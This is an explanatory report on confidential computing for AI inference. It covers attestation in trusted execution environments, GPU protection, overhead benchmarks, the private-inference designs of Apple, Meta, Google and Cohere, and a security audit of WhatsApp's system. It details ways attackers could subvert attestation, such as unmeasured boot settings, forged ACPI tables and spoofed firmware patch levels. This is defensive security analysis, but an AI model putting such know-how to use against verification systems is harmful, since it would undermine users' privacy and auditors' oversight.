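# Verifying privacy and policy compliance of AI inference in trusted execution environments

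## What does a trusted execution environment prove, and to whom?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the people who run the machine should not be able to read or alter its contents. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it loaded there. Encryption has long protected files on a disk and messages on a network. Using TEEs to protect data while a program needs it in readable form is called confidential computing.

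AI companies use the technique for private inference, running a model inside a TEE so that neither the company nor the data centre operator can read users' prompts. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller firm Tinfoil all have such systems in production. People who work on AI governance want outsiders to be able to check which models a company runs and whether it applies its safety and access rules, preferably without seeing users' conversations. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that much of this checking could rely on the evidence that private AI services already produce for their customers. Judging that argument requires knowing what the evidence contains and who can check it.

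### The parties and what each wants hidden

To produce an answer, the hardware needs the prompt, the output and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) unencrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from this requirement. It judges methods for computing on encrypted data too immature for large models. Purely cryptographic proofs of which model produced an output also exist, but according to Gloria Z they slow inference by several orders of magnitude. So someone's machine has to hold everything in readable form, and the parties have to agree on whose machine that will be.

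The user wants prompts and answers hidden from everyone else. The model owner wants the weights and the model's design hidden from the users and from whoever runs the machines. The operator, typically a cloud company, wants to host the model and the users' data and be able to show that it can see neither. The provider, the company that offers the AI service, may want to keep its serving software private. An auditor wants to check the provider's claims and does not need to see any user's data. One firm can hold several of these roles. The provider is often also the model owner, as when a laboratory serves its own model on rented machines.

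### Isolation, measurement and the chip's key

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and can read the memory of all of them. A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory contents. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary encryption key, and the memory controller on the chip encrypts data written to memory and decrypts data read back. The hypervisor still allocates memory and disk space, but it can read the machine's data only in encrypted form. It can still track which parts of memory the machine uses and when.

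*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the trusted computing base of AMD's version, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It consists of AMD's hardware and firmware and the software inside the protected machine. The hypervisor, the host's start-up firmware (BIOS), attached devices and the cloud company's management software are outside it, and AMD assumes that any of them may be hostile. AMD does not guarantee availability, so the operator can always switch the machine off.

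Isolation alone is of little use to a remote party, who cannot tell a protected machine from an imitation. Trusted execution environments therefore also use measurement. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. During a measured boot, each stage hashes the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel. A tampered kernel cannot hide the change, because the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's hash.

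AMD's firmware does something similar with the initial memory of a virtual machine. It goes through the memory page by page and updates a running value, the launch digest. Slightly simplified, Powell gives the rule as

LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

where ‖ means joining end to end. Because each new value includes the last, the final digest depends on every page, on its type and on the order of loading.

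The third ingredient is a secret that belongs to one chip. AMD's processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware to derive the key that signs attestations, so a chip that reports older firmware signs with a different key. AMD's certificate authority certifies each key through a chain of two further certificates that ends at AMD's root certificate. The chip's secret and the maker's root certificate form the root of trust. Anyone who could obtain the secret, or persuade the maker to certify a false key, could forge attestations for software that never ran.

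### One attestation, step by step

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, issued it in January 2023. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, and the verifier is the party that checks it. The relying party acts on the result, and the endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware. A user's phone app can be both verifier and relying party.

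1. The verifier picks a large random number, a nonce, and sends it to the service.
2. The program inside the confidential virtual machine generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and puts the result into a 64-byte field that AMD leaves free for this kind of use.
3. The program asks the chip's security processor for a report. The request travels through the hypervisor, but under a key that the hypervisor does not have.
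4. The security processor writes the report. It contains the launch digest, the settings of the virtual machine (for example whether debugging is allowed), the firmware versions, the chip's identifier and the 64 bytes from step 2. The security processor then signs it.
5. The verifier fetches the certificates and follows the chain up to AMD's root. It checks the signature and the nonce, compares the launch digest with the value it expects, and looks up whether the firmware version has known holes.
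6. If everything matches, the relying party encrypts its secret with the public key from step 2 and sends it. Only the program in that virtual machine has the private key.

The secret in step 6 may be a user's prompt or the key that decrypts the model's weights. Sending the key this way is how a model owner can install a model on machines it does not control. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a program that presents the right attestation.

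The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record one good report, load different software and keep presenting the old report indefinitely. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the number. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the values inside the report may be much older than the signature, and that the machine's state may change right after signing. A launch digest describes what the machine loaded at start-up, which may have been weeks ago. Whether the same software is still in control depends on how well it resists modification while running, which the signature does not show.

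The first version of AMD's technology let only the owner of a virtual machine check it, and only during launch, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024). In the current version, the program inside the virtual machine can request a report at any time and send it to anyone. This change matters for auditors, who neither own the machine nor are present when it starts. An owner can still give the firmware a signed copy of the expected digest, and the firmware will then launch only a virtual machine that matches it.

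### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older design, protects a single program. The operating system stays outside the trusted boundary, so there is less code to trust. In early versions, the protected memory was small and developers had to write their software specially for SGX.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Existing software runs on them more or less unchanged, which is a major reason AI companies have adopted them. However, there is more software to trust and review, because the kernel, the drivers and every background service are inside the same boundary as the prompts.

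To use AWS Nitro Enclaves, a developer packages a program and the libraries it needs as a container, then converts the container into an enclave image. AWS's Nitro hardware runs this image in isolation from the rest of the server. The enclave has no network connection of its own and communicates only through a channel to its host. AWS operates the machines, supplies the isolating hardware and signs the attestations, so a user who distrusts AWS gains less than one who distrusts only the company renting from AWS.

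Processors of this kind can run language models without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the most detailed test of this option cited here, ran Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters inside SGX and TDX and found that throughput fell by less than 10% and delay rose by less than 20%. The largest models, however, need accelerators, and the main processor's encryption does not cover an accelerator's memory or processing cores.

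### How a GPU joins the protected area

NVIDIA built the first commercial trusted execution environment for GPUs into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but has documented the design only in outline. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced the design together from patents, open-source drivers and traffic intercepted on an H100.

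NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, then derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and the firmware's measurements. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that leads from this attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.

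The verifier next checks the GPU's signed report, which holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. It compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The user needs to switch the GPU into its ready state only after they match.

The processor and the GPU must also encrypt the data they exchange. The driver in the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive from it a set of keys for different kinds of traffic. The processor encrypts data into unprotected memory, and the GPU fetches it and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Anyone tapping the connection should see only ciphertext. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands are encrypted, but some of the accompanying metadata is not. They also read the GPU's control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields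 returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values whose purpose NVIDIA has not documented. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

The processor and the GPU produce separate reports, and somebody has to tie them together. RFC 9334 describes a composite device, in which a lead component gathers the other components' evidence and passes it on. Tinfoil's design is similar. A small program that runs first in the virtual machine fetches the GPU's attestation and adds the outcome to the report that the processor signs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service, run by NVIDIA, that compares the bundled evidence from both chips with known good values before the customer releases any secrets. The service is convenient, but it makes NVIDIA both the endorser and the verifier of its own hardware.

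### More than one GPU, and the cost

Large models do not fit on a single GPU, so the limit of one GPU per confidential virtual machine for some time excluded the most capable systems. NVIDIA first lifted the limit on Hopper with a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. The attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. To save time, NVIDIA left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, so confidentiality in this mode depends on nobody tapping those links.

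The next generation, Blackwell, closes that gap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, with encrypted links between them. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected area of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (CRN Asia, January 2026) reported that the system would be available from NVIDIA's partners starting in the second half of 2026.

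Speed matters because a provider would probably decline to use a trusted execution environment if it halved capacity. The most detailed measurements are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field with an interest in low numbers, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server and identified what caused the slowdown. Calculation on the GPU itself is barely slower, and the delay comes from communication. Every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and producing one step of output can take about 180 commands. In a synthetic test that sent the commands one at a time, each step took 2.41 times as long as without protection. When the program recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it as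 a single command, the factor fell to 1.04. With several GPUs, encryption also takes up roughly 10 to 18% of the bandwidth between them.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a less favourable result on the older H100. At fixed request rates, it reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, and a 22 to 28% longer wait for the first word of output. These throughput gaps are percentages of the slower, protected rate. As percentages of the unprotected rate, the losses are about 15% and 17%.

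| Source | Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200 GPUs, well-configured inference | about 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, inference software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, inference | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, inference | about 15–17% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, inference | 4–8% |

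NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal speed is near the best case in its own table. Wang and colleagues did no low-level profiling, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown they measured comes from the H100 and how much from software settings like those that cut Asad and Grunseid's throughput by a third. On current hardware with tuned software, performance overhead is a weak reason for a provider to refuse confidential inference. The overhead is higher for training. There is less evidence for models that span several servers, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They expect that traffic to be harder to protect with low overhead.

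### From the code that was loaded to what it does

If every check passes, the verifier can conclude that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash, but not yet that the software keeps prompts secret.

Gloria Z gives the example of a user who rents a Nitro Enclave for a personal AI agent and confirms by attestation that it runs the user's own software image, unaltered. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude for its reasoning and sends it prompts over the internet. Anthropic's servers are outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the prompts in readable form. This exposure involves no bug or attack. The isolation works, but the software sends the data out because its author wrote it that way.

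A claim about a program's behaviour therefore needs two premises. Attestation establishes that this machine loaded code with a particular hash, and code review establishes that code with that hash always or never does the thing in question. Without attestation, the server may be running something other than the published source code, and if the code is unknown, an attested hash doesn't show what it does. The inference also assumes that the hash covers everything that can change the program's behaviour, including settings, and that the program doesn't change after it is loaded.

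There is a further gap between the two premises, because reviewers read source code while chips measure the compiled program, and whoever compiles it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this risk arises when an interested party controls the build. If the model owner builds the program, for example, the user cannot rule out an added function that leaks prompts. Their first remedy is a reproducible build, which always produces an identical program, and so an identical hash, from the same source. Each party can then build its own copy and compare hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, from the compiler through the container to the final enclave image, and small differences such as embedded dates often make the hashes differ. Failing that, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source. They can also rely on an outside builder, such as GitHub's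 automated build service, to certify what it compiled, but then they have to trust that builder too.

Users rarely compile software themselves, and they cannot easily tell whether the server they reached runs the same software as everyone else's. To address this, the provider can publish the hash of each release in a transparency log, a public, append-only record built so that later changes can be detected. The user's app rejects any server whose attested hash is missing from the log. A provider that wanted to spy on one person with a doctored version would therefore have to publish that version's hash. The log does not prevent bad releases, but it gives reviewers a lasting record of them.

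### Accuracy, policy adherence and completeness

Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 essay during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the views in it are the author's own. A private AI service must convince strangers that its code keeps their prompts secret, which it does with attestation and reviewable code. Gloria Z argues that a provider could use the same method to prove that its software follows other rules. The software could pass every input through a safety classifier, require a signature from an authorisation module, record the computing resources each run uses, and append a summary to a transparency log at regular intervals. An auditor could then request the same attestation as any customer, read the same code, and confirm that the rules are in force without seeing any conversations. Companies have a commercial reason to build most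 of the technology this requires, because customers already pay for private AI.

In this scheme, the verifier checks a set of declarations. Suppose a provider says that its data centre of 10,000 GPUs does nothing but run certain approved models. One declaration might state that at 14:05 a particular server ran model M on input X, produced output Y and used a stated amount of computation. The declaration gives hashes in place of M, X and Y, which keeps their contents private. The hashes also commit the provider to those contents, because if it later substituted a different input, the hash would not match.

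The entry is accurate if it matches what ran, even if Y is not a correct answer to X. It would be inaccurate if the server had used a different model, or if the provider had overstated the computation to hide work it was doing elsewhere.

Policy adherence means that the run followed the stated rules. For example, the rules might require that the model M be on an approved list, that the input X pass through a filter, and that a log be kept. An accurate log entry can still fail the test of policy adherence if it records the use of a forbidden model.

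The declarations are complete if they leave out no significant amount of computation. Every entry could be true and within the rules even if some of the 10,000 GPUs ran undeclared work for an afternoon.

Gloria Z concludes that if the hardware's security holds and the review is thorough, an auditor can "perhaps" verify accuracy and policy adherence in the same process that verifies privacy. The logic is sound as far as it goes, since all three are then properties of attested code, but the auditor has more to do than the customer. The attested program itself must write the declaration and sign it with a key tied to the attestation; otherwise the provider could write the entries by hand. The program's hash also may not establish which model ran. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a general loader that accepts different models, so the weights have to be measured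 separately. Besides looking for any route by which data could leave, as in a privacy review, the reviewer has to establish that no request can reach the model without passing through the filter.

Completeness is a separate requirement in the essay, and code review cannot meet it. An attestation covers only the virtual machine that produced it. It does not show a second virtual machine on the same server, or a rack of GPUs from which nobody has requested a report, so evidence about undeclared work must come from elsewhere.

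## How can an outsider check that an AI service cannot read or keep prompts?

AI companies have done more to make their privacy claims checkable than any other claims about their services. Apple, Meta and Google each run private inference for the general public, and each has published how a phone verifies a server before sending it anything. The companies agree on most of the requirements but differ a good deal in how much an outsider can confirm without trusting the company.

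### Services in use and services under test

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle. Apple's design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers built on its own chips. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run the service in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. That version started without the full set of safeguards, which would arrive gradually during a summer preview, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

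WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises unread messages, suggests wording and lets users chat with an AI model. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, published the design in June 2025 and revised it in October 2026. Google's Private AI Compute supports features on Pixel phones, including Magic Cue and the Recorder app (InfoQ, 2025). Tinfoil's service is also in production.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, added an encrypted tier to its dedicated hosting service, Model Vault, on September 16, 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the tier as a beta that customers must ask to join.

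OpenAI's Private Inference is at an earlier stage. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented it at a developer event on September 29, 2026 and announced a pilot with a small group of customers on November 25. The product is an alpha version with no announced price, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs describes a design rather than a product.

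### One prompt, from the phone to the model and back

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) sets out the exchange in enough detail to follow a single request.

1. The app obtains an anonymous credential from Meta. The credential proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app, without showing whose. The app checks it against keys that another company, Fastly, distributes, so that Meta cannot quietly give one user a specially marked credential.
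2. The app downloads the public key of Meta's gateway, also from Fastly, and checks that Meta signed it.
3. The app encrypts a connection request with that key and sends it to a relay run by Fastly. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the contents. It removes the address and forwards the rest to the gateway, which checks the credential and picks a confidential virtual machine without knowing who is asking. This arrangement is called Oblivious HTTP.
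4. The machine replies with an attestation, and most of the checking happens here. The app runs the usual checks on an AMD report: certificates, nonce, public key, firmware version and settings. It also checks that Cloudflare, which keeps the log of releases, has signed each component, and that none has expired or been revoked.
5. Only now does the app send the messages. A front-end program, the orchestrator, receives them and passes them to the machines that run the models.
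6. The answer returns under a key that only the user's device and the selected machine hold. In a longer conversation the app sends the whole history again with each request, because the server has not kept it.

The app's code contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions and Cloudflare's public key, so a dishonest server cannot supply substitutes. However, the app verifies only the orchestrator, which then verifies the model machines using its own rules or those the app sent, whichever are stricter. The user therefore relies on the orchestrator's code to perform this second check correctly, and a reviewer has to confirm that it does.

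Before sending a request, an Apple device checks that the measurement of every server in a small group matches a release in a public log, then encrypts the request to those servers. Cohere's customers install a proxy on their own machines to do the verification. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that with AMD processors, the proxy sends a nonce and checks the evidence itself, except for the GPU's evidence, which NVIDIA's online service checks. With Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. At launch, Kerner found it unclear whether verification happened once at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy verifies before each session, and every response also carries an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

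Google's arrangement relies more on the company's own judgement. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the phone and a front-end server attest to each other, but Google's internal systems decide whether a server's measurements are acceptable. A server that passes receives a secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can prove they hold it. This process confirms to the phone that Google approved the server, which is a weaker check than comparing the server against an independent record.

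### What privacy needs besides encryption

Encryption lets only the attested program read the prompt, but that program could still write it to a log, save it for later, or expose it to an engineer who logs in. The published designs try to prevent this, and to stop anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.

Every design leaves some outgoing channel open, because engineers need to see errors to maintain the service. Apple's servers have no general logging system and can send out only records that Apple has specified in advance and audited. Meta's virtual machines have no ordinary network interface, and a line of text can leave only if it matches a list of approved patterns. That list is part of the measured software, so loosening it would change the hash. Logs can leave freely during start-up until the machine generates the key that users will encrypt to, after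 which it cannot return to that phase. Google blocks outgoing data by default and combines usage data inside TEEs, so it sees only anonymous totals.

Meta exports numerical counters without filtering them inside the TEE, on the grounds that they contain no user data. That is probably true of counters written in good faith, but a programmer who wanted to leak text could encode it in the numbers. A reviewer therefore has to read the code that sets the counters as well as the log filter.

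Deletion is harder to prove than secrecy. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete a request, so the software has to do it. Apple's inference program deletes the data when it finishes. The server also encrypts its data volume with keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so any leftover data is unreadable after a restart. Meta gives the orchestrator no database and turns off the persistent cache that would otherwise carry intermediate results from one request to the next.

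Dittmar and colleagues found a way to send their own requests to Apple's model and confirmed that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is expected if Apple deletes the data, but it is weak evidence of deletion because a server could keep a copy and never use it in an answer.

According to the write-up of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2025), administrators can still log in over SSH, the standard remote login tool, if a rule only forbids it, but not if SSH is removed. Apple left remote login and debugging tools off its servers, and Google allows no exception for emergencies. Meta's engineers can use a diagnostic program inside the virtual machine, which offers a small fixed set of functions and limits how often they can run some of them. The limit matters because many harmless-looking measurements, taken quickly, might together reveal something about a user's data.

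The machines also need to keep their keys from unverified software. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, each virtual machine in its system creates its own key pair and shares it only with machines that have passed attestation, so that any of them can answer a request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired program with a known flaw, which would still produce a genuine attestation and might receive the key unless someone had withdrawn its permission. Meta withdraws permission through expiry dates, which are weeks away for the basic system image, and through a list of revoked releases that it publishes every three hours. The virtual machine takes the time from an authenticated source, because otherwise its host could turn back the clock and revive an expired release.

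### Why it matters which machine gets the request

Apple assumes that a capable attacker with physical access might break into an individual server. If the attacker could also direct a particular journalist's requests to that server, the other protections would do little to protect the journalist. Apple calls its defence against this "target diffusion". A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, a single-use credential authorises the request without naming the user, and the load balancer chooses servers without receiving information that identifies the user.

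If an attacker controls c of N servers, and a phone encrypts each request to k servers chosen at random, the chance that a given request is readable on a compromised server is about ck/N when that fraction is small. With illustrative values (not Apple's) of one compromised server in 1,000 and k = 1, the chance is 0.1% per request. After 1,000 independent requests, the chance that at least one has reached the compromised server is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a heavy user may well have a request exposed eventually. But the attacker cannot choose whose requests to catch, and receives them without a name attached, unless the text itself identifies the user.

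All this depends on the relay company and the provider not combining what they know. It also depends on the details of the credentials. Dittmar and colleagues found weaknesses in those used by Apple's system, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) found others in Meta's.

Services differ in how well they hide the user's identity. For some WhatsApp features, requests travel directly to a machine once the system has chosen it, and Meta may see the user's internet address. Meta then relies on random selection later in the process, a minimum number of machines to choose from and limits on retries. Cohere gives each customer dedicated machines, so it necessarily knows whose vault it is running, even though it can't read the prompts. An attacker could therefore target a particular customer's vault. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access among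 the risks it does not fully eliminate.

### What outsiders may inspect

The table compares the four services whose companies have published detailed accounts.

| Service | What the user's software checks | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Each server's measurement, against a public log | All production programs in compiled form, part of the source code, and a test version that runs on a Mac |
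| WhatsApp's Private Processing | The orchestrator's measurement, against releases signed by Cloudflare | Compiled programs, for eligible researchers; models and system prompts stay private |
| Google's Private AI Compute (November 2025) | The front-end server, and a key Google issues after its own internal check | Published hashes and a summary of a commissioned audit |
| Cohere's Model Vault, encrypted tier | Processor, GPU and software, against a published policy | Source code with reproducible builds, but not the hardware makers' firmware |

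According to 凤凰网's summary, OpenAI's product page promises strict and verifiable controls, which is too general to compare with these. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone whose data the program handles, including users, be able to audit its source code.

Apple is the most open of the three consumer services, but its openness has two practical limits. First, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software, so a phone may use a release for weeks before any outsider has examined it. The logged hash still commits Apple to that exact software, so reviewers can discover misconduct later. Second, Apple's builds are not reproducible, as Dittmar and colleagues note, and the compiled programs lack the labels that make them easier to read. Researchers can study the exact program that ran, so they don't need to check whether it matches the source, but the work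 is slow. Dittmar and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the software on the phone and the Mac to establish that it mostly follows the published protocol.

For the version in Google's data centres, Apple also promises to keep a ledger of all the hardware in the fleet, and to base attestation on at least two roots of trust from different makers for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Although confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the host's software, Apple treats that software as part of the trusted computing base, because privileged software outside the virtual machine might still extract secrets through side channels. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the host software too, and Google Cloud describes an open-source version that the two companies engineered for this purpose.

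Meta's log offers weaker protection against tampering than many transparency logs. Those use a Merkle tree, in which each new summary value depends on all the earlier entries, so anyone can detect a later change. Meta notes that its log is instead a simple list that Cloudflare maintains. Users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly, or outsiders have to keep their own copies and compare them. Meta also lets users export a record of their requests, including the attestations of all the TEEs that processed them, but they have to turn this feature on first. Apple's users can review logs on their devices too, but Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple doesn't tell them at the time whether a request stays on the device or goes to the cloud, and offers no setting that restricts its AI features to the device.

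For its first release, Google relied mainly on experts it commissioned. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the architecture followed by closer study of selected components. Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence and to make more of the code and compiled programs inspectable. TPUs, Google's specialised chips, run the models on what the company calls a hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Outsiders have to take more of that on trust than they would with a processor whose attestations they can check directly.

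Apple also commissioned a member firm of Ernst & Young to examine whether the controls over Private Cloud Compute operated effectively from May 2025 to April 2026, according to a report published by Apple (2026). Such examinations can cover things that no hash captures, including how staff handle hardware. However, they describe a past period or a particular version, and a user cannot repeat them.

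As documented, Cohere offers the most complete way to check running software against its source code. According to Kerner, Cohere was still planning at the September launch to open its full serving software to outsiders. Its documentation now describes the code as open source and reproducibly built. Some low-level firmware from the hardware and cloud companies remains closed. Attestation can show which firmware version is present, but customers cannot read the code to see what it does.

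### Zero data retention is a different kind of assurance

Many business customers have a simpler protection, called zero data retention. *OpenAI Previews ‘Private Safety Processing’ for ZDR Customers* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes OpenAI's version as a commitment not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request. It applies to eligible customers who use OpenAI's API, and it has an exception, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*.

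The customer can't observe whether OpenAI keeps its commitment, though the commitment may well be sincere and legally binding. With ordinary inference, the prompt is readable on machines the provider controls, and an engineer who turns on extra logging during an outage could save thousands of prompts by mistake. Apple gives almost the same example to explain why it built its own system. If the customer ever found out that prompts had been saved, the remedy would be a claim for breach of contract.

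With a technical guarantee, a provider that wanted to start keeping prompts would have to change the measured software. The customer's device would then refuse to connect, or the new version would have to appear in the log, where a reviewer might find it. The guarantee also matters when someone else demands the data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that a lawsuit by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A company that has kept no chats has none to produce, whether a contract or a technical control prevented it from keeping them. If a court ordered the company to start keeping records, a contract would do little to prevent this, but a logged and attested system would at least make the change visible. The paper also cautions that such systems are not equivalent to end-to-end encryption, since users still have to trust chip makers, relay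 operators and abuse monitoring.

A service can provide assurance that it cannot read prompts without assurance that it cannot keep them, or the reverse. Memory encryption keeps Cohere's staff from reading a prompt, but it would not stop an attested program from saving a copy. Cohere's documentation describes zero data retention as a separate setting. Reviewers can check it by looking in the open source code for anything that writes prompts to storage.

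OpenAI's offer for businesses also has two parts. The first is Private Inference. The second combines zero data retention with automated safety checks. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*, these checks show OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. A customer with only the second part must still trust OpenAI to keep its staff from reading prompts while the model is running, because no hardware barrier prevents it.

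Anthropic announced a related plan in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, the plan stores a customer's data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's own keys. This gives the customer control over stored records, but it does not by itself hide the prompt from the machine that runs the model.

### What stays visible when everything works

Cohere states that an observer can still see when a request arrives, how large it is and which model it calls. Apple's load balancers need similar information to direct a request to the right model. A large upload followed by a short answer might suggest that someone asked for a document summary, and a burst of requests at three in the morning may hint at the customer's working hours.

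Timing can also undo anonymity. Someone who sees a phone send a message to the relay and a request reach the data centre a moment later can guess that the two are linked. NCC Group (2025) raised such attacks in its review of Google's system. Google called the risk theoretical and said that traffic from many users adds enough noise to make matching difficult. That is reasonable for a busy service on millions of phones, but the noise gives less protection to someone using a small service at a quiet hour.

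Meta's staff can see how hard a virtual machine's processor and GPUs are working and how much power the GPUs draw, though Meta limits the time resolution of its system measurements. Meta also hides the amount of traffic between the orchestrator and the models that classify inputs, because an observer might otherwise use message sizes to infer how a model classified someone's text.

The provider also holds account data. Apple's identity service must identify the user and device it authorises. It then signs a token without access to the token's final form, a technique called a blind signature, so Apple should not be able to recognise the token when it comes back with a request, or link that request to an account. A provider serving business customers knows who pays and roughly how much they use.

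The most direct disclosure happens when the model uses an outside tool. If a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model may write a search query based on the prompt and the conversation. The query leaves the TEE as plain text, passes through Meta's ordinary systems and goes to a search company. Meta allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, and does not attach the user's identity, but the queries have enough room to name an illness, an employer and a town. Meta relies partly on instructions to the model to keep personal details out of the queries, and it does not release the system prompts containing those instructions to researchers. The user can read each query in the app once the answer arrives, and can turn web search off.

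## What has review of the code found, and what has it missed?

Attestation identifies the code that will handle a prompt, but someone still has to read that code to judge whether it keeps the prompt private. Two security firms reviewed the code for WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch and published their findings. In November 2026, a series of incidents tested several smaller services, which publish their code and rely mostly on volunteers to check it.

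### What Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system

Meta hired Trail of Bits to look for ways that outsiders or Meta's own engineers could access users' messages. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and deployed machines. They later spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes. They reported 28 issues, which had the following status by August 2025:

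| Severity | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of the high-severity issues in detail. In all four, an attacker could have broken the privacy guarantee while the phone still accepted the attestation.

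The first flaw concerned settings that the virtual machine loaded after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used one of them to load extra code at start-up that copied out every message. The hash would not have changed, because the chip had computed it before the settings were loaded. Meta now allows only a fixed list of settings, and the machine rejects any value that is longer than 50 characters or contains unusual symbols. Trail of Bits concludes that software in a TEE must either measure every input or treat it as hostile.

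When an operating system starts, it reads ACPI tables, which list the machine's devices and how to use them. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables, and WhatsApp's measurement did not cover them. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to protected memory, and the operating system would have granted that access. Meta replaced its bootloader with one that compares the tables with an expected hash. That hash is part of the launch digest, so a change to it would show up in the public log.

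The third issue could have let compromised old firmware pass as up to date. AMD fixes security holes in its firmware with numbered patches, and the WhatsApp app was supposed to refuse machines with old patch levels. But the app took the patch level from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could have put a newer number. AMD's certificate for the signing key also contains the patch level, and firmware can't forge the certificate. The app now checks the report against the certificate and enforces minimum patch levels written into its own code.

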